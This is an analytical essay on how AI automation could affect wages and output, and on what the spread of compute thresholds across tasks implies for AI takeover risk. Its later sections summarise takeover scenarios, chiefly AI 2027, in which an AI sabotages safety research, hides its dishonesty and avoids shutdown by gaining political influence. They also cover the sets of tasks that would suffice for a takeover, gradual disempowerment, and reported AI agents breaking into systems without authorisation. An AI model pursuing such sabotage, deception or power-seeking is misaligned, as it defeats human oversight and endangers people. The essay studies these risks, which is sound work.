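| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
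| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9% a year, because capital is plentiful but there are too few tasks it can do. Above 9%, wages grow more slowly than output, and above 18%, automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates.

The thresholds in the table are generous, because the households in these simulations end up saving 56% of output. *GATE* uses an estimate of about 27% for the world. At that saving rate, capital in Korinek and Suh's model would grow by only 3.5% a year, and wages would collapse if AI took over more than 3.5% of the remaining tasks each year.

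To protect wages, the tail of compute thresholds would also have to be very long. Under the generous limit of 18% a year, with compute growing by 1.15 OOMs a year, each OOM could automate no more than about 14% of the remaining tasks, and going from 61% to 99% automated would have to take 23 OOMs. With today's saving rate, it would have to take about 120, far more than the 28 OOMs that the highest physical and software limits in *GATE* allow. If compute growth fell to 0.3 OOMs a year, the same increase in automation would need to take only about six OOMs under the generous limit. Slow compute growth, laws or customers' preferences are therefore more plausible ways to sustain wages than the difficulty of the tasks alone.

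Even if there are always tasks left to automate, wages may eventually fall if the economy also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to the scenario in which AI automates 1% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. The fixed resource makes each new machine less useful, so investment slows and automation eventually outpaces it.

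Society can also choose to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if AI could do everything. They also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the economy would give up a growing amount of output.

The share of income that goes to workers can fall even if wages rise. As automated tasks become cheap, people spend relatively more on the tasks AI can't do, which helps protect workers' share. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models AI that improves as it collects data, finds that when tasks are poor substitutes, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs this effect, so capital's share of income grows.

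### Which work would still matter

Some of the tasks that remain unautomated need not hold the economy back. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) calls work "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" if it can. Its examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and literature, which people value but could have in fixed amounts while the rest of the economy grew. The paper's July 2025 draft called supplementary work "accessory" work.

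His main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people. He assumes that AI can do every task at some finite cost in compute, and that compute grows without limit. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, the amount of work AI did would keep growing while the amount people did stayed fixed. Moving some compute to the human half would then add more to output than leaving it all on AI's half. Compute keeps moving in this way until AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

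At that point, people no longer limit output. They add to it as extra computers would, so their wages depend on how much compute their work saves. Restrepo estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 10 to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The AI industry earned $10,000 a year per chip in 2025. At that rate, someone whose work needed a whole brain's computing power could earn at most $100,000 to $10 million a year. Many workers today may earn far less than this limit. But the limit doesn't rise as the economy grows, so workers' share of income falls towards zero as compute grows.

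The cost of compute also limits wages for supplementary work. If people doing this work earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, firms would automate it. Therapists or waiters may keep their jobs because their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no compute at all. A group of workers could always leave and produce without compute, so the market must pay them at least what they would produce that way. This argument works only if they wouldn't also need scarce land or energy. Wages could still fall below today's level, because today's workers already benefit from computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages fall after the collapse to what people would earn with no automation, which is much less than they earn at the start of the simulations.

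How suddenly wages change depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by what AI can do. If AI can do a task long before there is enough compute to use it widely, workers leave the task gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is already plentiful when AI becomes able to do the task, firms automate it at once. Some workers then suddenly lose income, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large temporary premium. *GATE*'s default figures suggest that sudden automation is more likely for the hardest tasks, since a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the digital workers available for them a thousandfold.

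The two models also differ on how fast output could grow if AI automated science. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a fixed rate, so automating science raises the growth rate permanently, but only once. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy reinvests its output in more capital for research, and sufficiently advanced automation can make growth accelerate without limit. Neither result is a forecast, since real research would eventually run into limits on energy and materials.

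### Why the first tasks may be worth little

The formulas treat tasks as separate, but people often learn something in one task that they need in the next. A lawyer who has read a client's letters knows what to look for in the contract. If AI reads the letters, the lawyer has to read a summary, ask about gaps, and perhaps go back to the originals.

Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps, and each handover between a person and AI takes the person half an hour of explaining or catching up. If AI takes over one step in the middle, the person saves an hour of work but spends an hour on the two handovers, so the job still takes ten hours of the person's time. If AI does everything except one step in the middle, the person spends two hours on the job, including the handovers. Automating that last step then saves two hours, even though the step itself takes only one.

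This makes output rise even later than the formula implies. It also fits Davidson's argument that firms may be unable to reorganise a job around AI until AI can do most of it. Better records could weaken the effect by letting AI pass on what it has learned. But where much of what workers know is unrecorded, AI might be able to do half of the steps in an office's work without changing its output much.

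The rising cost of accuracy can have the opposite effect on the last part of each task. Li and colleagues estimate that when AI sorts images into two categories, a small system replaces 80% of the human labour and a medium-sized one replaces 91%. With 500 categories, further improvement quickly becomes expensive. Increasing the number of training steps by 10% raises the labour saved by about 5% in a small system but only 1% in a medium-sized one. The benefit of a larger model falls from about 3% to less than half a percent.

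Firms may therefore stop at a point where AI does most of a task and people check the rest. This would limit output much more than completely automating most tasks. If AI did 90% of every task and people did the other 10%, each person could finish at most ten times as much work, however cheap AI became. If AI completely automated 90% of tasks, the limit would be 35 times if workers didn't move to the remaining tasks and 345 times if they did.

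The estimates come from classifying images, and the cost of making AI more accurate may rise more slowly in other work. A new training method could also lower that cost for many tasks at once. If so, AI could take over the remaining checks quickly, and output could jump even if the set of tasks AI can partly do stayed the same.

### Changing tasks

*GATE* uses a fixed value for how easily one task can substitute for another and includes no new tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that real tasks may combine in more complicated ways and that new ones may appear as automation advances.

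Tasks could become easier or harder to substitute for one another. When human work becomes expensive, firms can redesign products to need less of it, as furniture makers did when they began selling flat packs for customers to assemble. The remaining tasks would then hold output back less than today's estimates suggest. But the last human tasks might be impossible to replace, such as taking legal responsibility for a decision. If ρ fell from −0.65 to −5 by the time AI had automated 90% of tasks, and workers did not move into the remaining tasks, the labour aggregate could reach at most 1.6 times its starting level, instead of 35 times.

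New tasks could matter just as much. Suppose AI learns to do 99% of today's tasks, but new work that only people can do keeps the automated share of all tasks at 90%. If workers didn't switch tasks, output could then rise to at most 35 times its starting level, instead of 1,200 times. It is harder to say whether this would slow growth in what people value, since the new tasks might exist only because people had become rich enough to want them.

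## What the spread implies for stories of sudden takeover

A sudden takeover is a loss of human control over AI within months, too fast for governments, companies or rival AI systems to prevent. A wide spread of compute thresholds seems to make one less likely. If AI automates work gradually over years, people have time to notice dangerous behaviour, and no developer can easily get far ahead of the others. But the strength of this argument depends on which tasks a takeover requires.

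### What the story requires

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a detailed example of a sudden takeover story. It requires one developer's AI to pull far ahead within months in most of the abilities that matter for gaining power, while nobody else has anything comparable. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control. They say they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

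In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain leads rivals that start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's AI becomes misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It could probably copy itself to outside servers and avoid detection if it tried. |
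| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 can do all of OpenBrain's coding. |
| Late 2027 | Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials votes to carry on, because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has superintelligence. |
| 2028 and 2029 | AI makes most important decisions in the company and the government, and robots build factories that make more robots. |
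| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. |

The AI Futures Project describes the early part of this sequence in detail, and Lifland covered the rest on the AXRP podcast. The takeover is mostly political. Officials and managers hand decisions to the AI because it makes better ones than they do. In a short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI's remaining opponents lose their credibility, and it has so much influence over the US government that a shutdown is very unlikely.

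Agent-4 never tries to escape. Lifland explained that an escaped AI would have few chips to run on, because the leading companies control most of them, and that someone might catch it. By staying, Agent-4 can use the company's chips and advise some of the most powerful people in the world.

In Lifland's account, people lose their last chance to regain control in late 2027. The AI then waits more than two years to be extremely confident that its robots can keep it running without human help. Lifland puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources.

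The sudden part of the story therefore lasts about nine months, from automated coding in March to superintelligence in December. The AI Futures Project thinks progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, this part would last almost four years.

OpenBrain's large lead may be the most dated part of the scenario. Lifland said that the group started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and that it now expects a closer race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Lifland thinks a close race would give companies more power to check each other and would narrow the gap between the leader's private systems and those available to the public. It could also make each company more afraid to slow down, and the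 one that won the government's favour might still overpower the rest.

### Why a wide spread seems to count against it

A lead measured in months gives a company an advantage in only some tasks. If thresholds are evenly spread and rivals follow the same path as the leader, the size of that advantage is

share of tasks only the leader can do = lead in years × OOMs gained a year ÷ width of the spread in OOMs

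The table compares the recent growth rate of effective compute, about 1.15 OOMs a year, with the 5.2 OOMs a year that would result if software improved ten times as fast.

| Lead | 10-OOM spread, recent growth | 4-OOM spread, recent growth | 10-OOM spread, fast growth | 4-OOM spread, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 3 months | 3% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| 9 months | 9% | 22% | 39% | 98% |

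At the recent rate of growth, a company nine months ahead could do only 9% more of the economy's tasks than its rivals if the spread were ten OOMs wide. That probably wouldn't be enough to overpower everyone else, unless the 9% included something decisive. With fast growth and a four-OOM spread, the same lead covers almost the whole range. A sudden takeover by one company therefore depends heavily on the research feedback loop.

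The scenario includes such a loop. By June 2027, OpenBrain's AI has made overall progress about five times as fast. In July, rival American companies release systems almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. At OpenBrain's faster pace, this six-month lag is a large gap in ability, equal to about two and a half years of ordinary progress.

A wide spread should also give earlier warning, because AI would gain some dangerous abilities years before others. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives an example from the scenario, in which AI masters hacking before making biological weapons. Governments have to confront the security risks of hacking first, so some regulation may already exist by the time AI gains the deadlier ability.

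Misaligned systems might also reveal themselves by attempting things they can't yet manage. But an AI that knew it was too weak to succeed would have a reason to behave well until it was stronger, so people might see no failed attempts at all.

Finally, AI would depend on people for the tasks automated last. If these include repairing power lines and building chip factories, an AI that got rid of people too early would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. *AI 2027* accounts for this by having its AI wait until 2030 to get rid of people, but the AI already has control while it waits. Needing people's labour gives it a reason to keep them alive and working, but doesn't require it to obey them.

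### Erdil and Besiroglu on conflict with AI

Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with much of the story, beginning with the importance of superintelligence. Besiroglu told Patel he expects AI to surpass people across a broad range of abilities, but he doesn't find the concept of superintelligence very useful, because AI could speed up the economy enormously before it was better than people at everything, and an AI that was better at everything might be too slow or expensive to change much. Erdil made a similar point about Go, where AI improved steadily past the human level and nothing special happened when it reached that level.

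Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that AI would form a separate economy. Patel relayed Kokotajlo's question about when the robots of an "AI economy" would have more physical power than people. Erdil replied that Kokotajlo was assuming a separate economy, probably because he believes in a software-only feedback loop. Besiroglu thinks AI would do much better by using existing markets and supply chains than by setting up on an island.

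Erdil accepts that AI will eventually do most of the economy's work, and that AI systems could probably take over if they coordinated. But he argues that an imbalance of power doesn't determine what the stronger side will do. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, for example, but has little to gain from it. AI would develop within human laws and norms, and would lose something by breaking them. If AI already received nearly all the world's income, it would gain little by taking the rest.

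Patel answered by citing the Spanish conquest of the Americas and the East India Company's conquest of India. In both cases, the newcomers took over even though they relied on local workers and joined the existing economy. Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, but divisions among the conquerors didn't save the people they conquered. Patel added that copies of the same AI might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

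Erdil isn't sure that AI systems would see themselves as one group, and points out that young people don't unite against the old. But his main reason for doubting a takeover is that the AI systems of the time showed no sign of wanting one. When Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which models planned to cheat on coding problems, Erdil compared the models to students who get a test with the answers printed on the back.

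Besiroglu also thinks people misunderstand what causes wars. Different goals aren't enough, because both sides can usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Wars tend to also need a cause such as a mistaken view of the other side's strength or a refusal to bargain over something sacred. Patel objected that a peaceful deal can still be a takeover if the weaker side gives up because it has no chance of winning. Besiroglu replied that he would worry much less about a peaceful transfer of power, and that people could benefit from living in a far larger economy.

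Besiroglu's reply gives a good reason to expect less violence, but he accepts that AI may come to decide most of what happens in the world. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how the AI treats people and whether they could ever take back control.

A stronger argument against sudden conquest by one country is Erdil's doubt that a one-year lead in AI would make it safe to attack a nuclear power. The missiles that China had in 1990, or Russia in the 1970s, might be good enough to deter an attack even today. But missiles offer less protection against an AI that a government has put in charge of its own ministries, as happens in *AI 2027*.

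Later in 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu returned to the subject with their colleague Matthew Barnett in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It criticises Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering too little evidence for the claim in its title. Many takeover stories do lack evidence, but so do confident predictions that AI will keep to human laws once it no longer needs people.

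### A takeover needs only some of the tasks

The argument from a wide spread has a gap, because an AI could take over without being able to do every task in the economy. It would need only a sufficient set, meaning a group of abilities that together are enough to take control. The date depends on the hardest task in that set. If there is more than one sufficient set, the date depends on the easiest:

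compute needed for a takeover = the lowest value, across all sufficient sets, of the highest threshold in the set

Suppose an economy has ten tasks and AI learns one a year, in this invented order: routine writing, programming, hacking, AI research, persuasion, long-term planning, laboratory work, running power plants and chip factories, plumbing, and nursing.

| Outcome | Tasks it requires | First possible in | Share of tasks AI can do by then |
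|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls a government, and people keep doing the physical work | Hacking, persuasion, planning | Year 6 | 60% |
| AI can also survive without people | The same three, plus running power plants and chip factories | Year 8 | 80% |
| AI can do everything | All ten | Year 10 | 100% |

If nursing took another 20 years to automate, the first two dates wouldn't change. The width of the whole spread is therefore a poor guide to when a takeover becomes possible. The timing of a few tasks matters much more. For example, if AI learned long-term planning in year three instead of year six, it could control a government in year five, as soon as it had learned persuasion.

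This reasoning can also support scepticism. A takeover that needs many different abilities probably needs at least one that arrives late. If three tasks are drawn at random from an even spread, the hardest lies three-quarters of the way up the range on average. With eight tasks, it lies 89% of the way up. Having several possible routes would make takeover possible earlier. With five unrelated sets of three tasks, the easiest set would become possible about halfway up the range on average, and with five sets of eight, about three-quarters of the way up. Nobody knows how many abilities a takeover needs or how many routes there are.

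People could also do some of the tasks for the AI. An AI with money can hire electricians, and one that advises a president can have officials give orders. Lifland described another writer's scenario in which an AI releases a deadly disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. In that case, the AI wouldn't need to be able to do the tasks that are automated last, because the survivors would do them.

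On the other hand, the set grows if the AI has capable opponents. Hacking skills that would defeat today's defences may fail against defenders who use equally good AI to find and fix the same flaws. If many companies and governments have similar systems, a takeover requires AI to beat those systems as well as people, or to win their cooperation. Lifland thinks several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, but isn't sure, because that would depend on how similar their goals were.

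### Far ahead at some tasks and behind at others

By the time AI can do the late tasks, it will probably be far better than people at the early ones. In the ten-task example, with one task per OOM, AI is three OOMs past the threshold for hacking when it learns long-term planning, and seven OOMs past it when it learns nursing. Erdil estimates that about five OOMs separate a club player from a world champion in chess. If the spread were only two OOMs, AI would be much closer to the human level at every task when it learned the last one.

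A wide spread therefore makes AI's abilities more uneven, which could make it more dangerous at a given share of automation. Exceptional skill at a task automated early might make up for being unable to do one automated later. For example, an AI that can't build a robot might steal enough money to buy a thousand. But extra skill doesn't always help. More compute adds nothing once an AI makes no mistakes in a spreadsheet, and even the best hacker can't break into a machine that isn't connected to anything.

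Tasks also have different thresholds in the AI Futures Project's scenario, yet progress is fast. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at carrying out AI experiments, but it chooses which ones to run only as well as a researcher in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. Two months later, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times as fast. OpenBrain still needs people, partly because scarce data and slow results make research judgement hard to train.

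Hacking may be automated early because it relies on programming, data is plentiful, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked. In the AI 2027 scenario, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can set thousands of copies looking for weaknesses at once.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on hacking tasks was faster than the earlier trend.

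While companies were testing them in 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These events make it harder to rely on Erdil's 2025 remark that AI shows no sign of wanting to take over, though exceeding the limits of a test is very different from seeking control of a country. They also show that AI can do real damage with a skill it acquires early, while still failing at much ordinary office work.

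Davidson thinks that when AI can replace all human cognitive work, people will very likely have built systems that could permanently disempower humanity if they wanted to. Whether they would do so is a separate question. By his definition, those systems could still lack a plumber's physical skills. His view also leaves open how much earlier AI might gain the ability to disempower humanity by mastering a smaller set of tasks.

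Davidson's framework can't predict whether AI will become skilled at deception before it can do a fifth of cognitive work or after it can do most of it. The framework can estimate economic milestones, such as when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of ten billion people. But Davidson says it can't predict when AI will be better than people at persuasion or deception, or when it will have situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. He thinks these abilities may be correlated with the economic milestones, but a correlation doesn't establish which comes first.

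The order in which AI systems gain abilities also affects how much warning people get. People will have years of experience with systems that misbehave clumsily if deception is a late ability. But if it comes early, the systems that would have given the clearest warnings may already know how to hide them. In *AI 2027*, incidents of dishonesty become rarer as OpenBrain trains Agent-3, and the company's staff can't tell whether the AI has become more honest or better at lying.

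### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control of AI without a sudden takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI becomes far better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. A police force could use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, and a company could raise its reported profits while its owners lost control of its assets. As AI runs more of society, the measured results keep improving, while people become less able to see or correct what is going wrong.

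Christiano's other route ends abruptly even though the automation in it is gradual. Training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is often a good way to score well. These systems behave usefully as long as it benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes many of them to fail or defect at about the same time, and people depend on them too much to recover.

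*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies, and used AI for its police and administration, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

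Each step could look sensible at the time, because a firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down to protect its workers might fall behind its neighbours. Losses of human influence could also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law. A wide spread of thresholds would slow this process without changing its direction. People who do the last tasks to be automated would keep some bargaining power, but only while those tasks remained important and hard to automate.

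Erdil finds the fear of losing control of the future too vague. He told Patel that, even without AI, he would be surprised if biological humans with something like today's culture were still making all the important decisions in a million years. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that many fears about AI are really fears of rapid change. Patel replied that AI might push the world in a different direction as well as speeding up change. Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for this.

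Besiroglu argues that being unable to follow how the world works is acceptable if it brings better medicines and machines. People already use ones they don't understand, and he would gladly understand even less. This is a good answer to the worry that AI's decisions will be too complicated for people, but it is less helpful on whether people could still object when those decisions went against them.

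Ownership might protect people better than understanding. Erdil expects wages to fall eventually, but thinks people will own enormous amounts of capital by then. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan described an earlier guest's argument for why AI systems might respect that property. If each generation of AI expects a more capable one to replace it, taking property from people who have become obsolete would set a precedent dangerous to itself. Lifland doubted this would hold, because intelligence has limits, so the most advanced AI might eventually have no successor to fear. He also thought a few companies or governments might decide the future in a fast transition, before such a system of trade could develop.

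The property argument is stronger if automation is slow and many AI systems compete, and a wide spread makes both more likely. The argument still requires governments to enforce the property rights of people they no longer need. Another possible safeguard is AI that faithfully advises its owner and warns of such changes early. That would help people see the problem, but they would still have to agree on a response, and each country could have a reason to let the others act first.

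### Whether a slower transition would be safer

A wide spread of compute thresholds across tasks is good evidence against a single jump from weak AI to AI that can do everything. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover, which also depends on AI's goals, the strength of its opponents, and which few tasks are enough for a takeover. Gradual automation therefore doesn't guarantee that a takeover won't happen, or that people will have time to prevent one.

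The time people would have to respond depends on the distance between the first clear warning and the last task in the sufficient set. In the ten-task example, hacking and long-term planning are three OOMs apart. Crossing that distance would take 2.6 years at the recent growth rate, or about seven months at 5.2 OOMs a year. Output could also be a misleading warning sign, because gradual automation can make it surge late. AI might already be close to the sufficient set while the economy still looked fairly normal.

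More warning also helps only if people act on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff detect signs of sabotage, and someone leaks a memo about them to *The New York Times*. The committee knows about the danger and votes to continue anyway. Lifland said the group tried to write a hopeful ending that would work even if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't find a realistic one because it was so hard to imagine rival countries waiting that long. A wider spread might give those countries time to negotiate, but also more years in which each could hope to win the race.

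Erdil argues that extra time is most useful when researchers have advanced AI to study. He thinks safety researchers limited to 2016 computing power would have discovered almost nothing that is useful today. If so, they would learn far more from ten years of gradually improving AI than from a ten-year pause beforehand. He uses this to argue against pausing. It is also a reason to want compute to grow slowly while AI is strong enough to study but too weak to take over.

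Erdil also distrusts detailed plans. Before the Second World War, he says, the British government expected bombing to cause more casualties in the first few weeks than it caused in six years. He would rather have good institutions that can adapt as events unfold. That is sensible advice if automation takes decades, but at the faster growth rate legislatures would have seven months, and few could pass and enforce a major law in that time.
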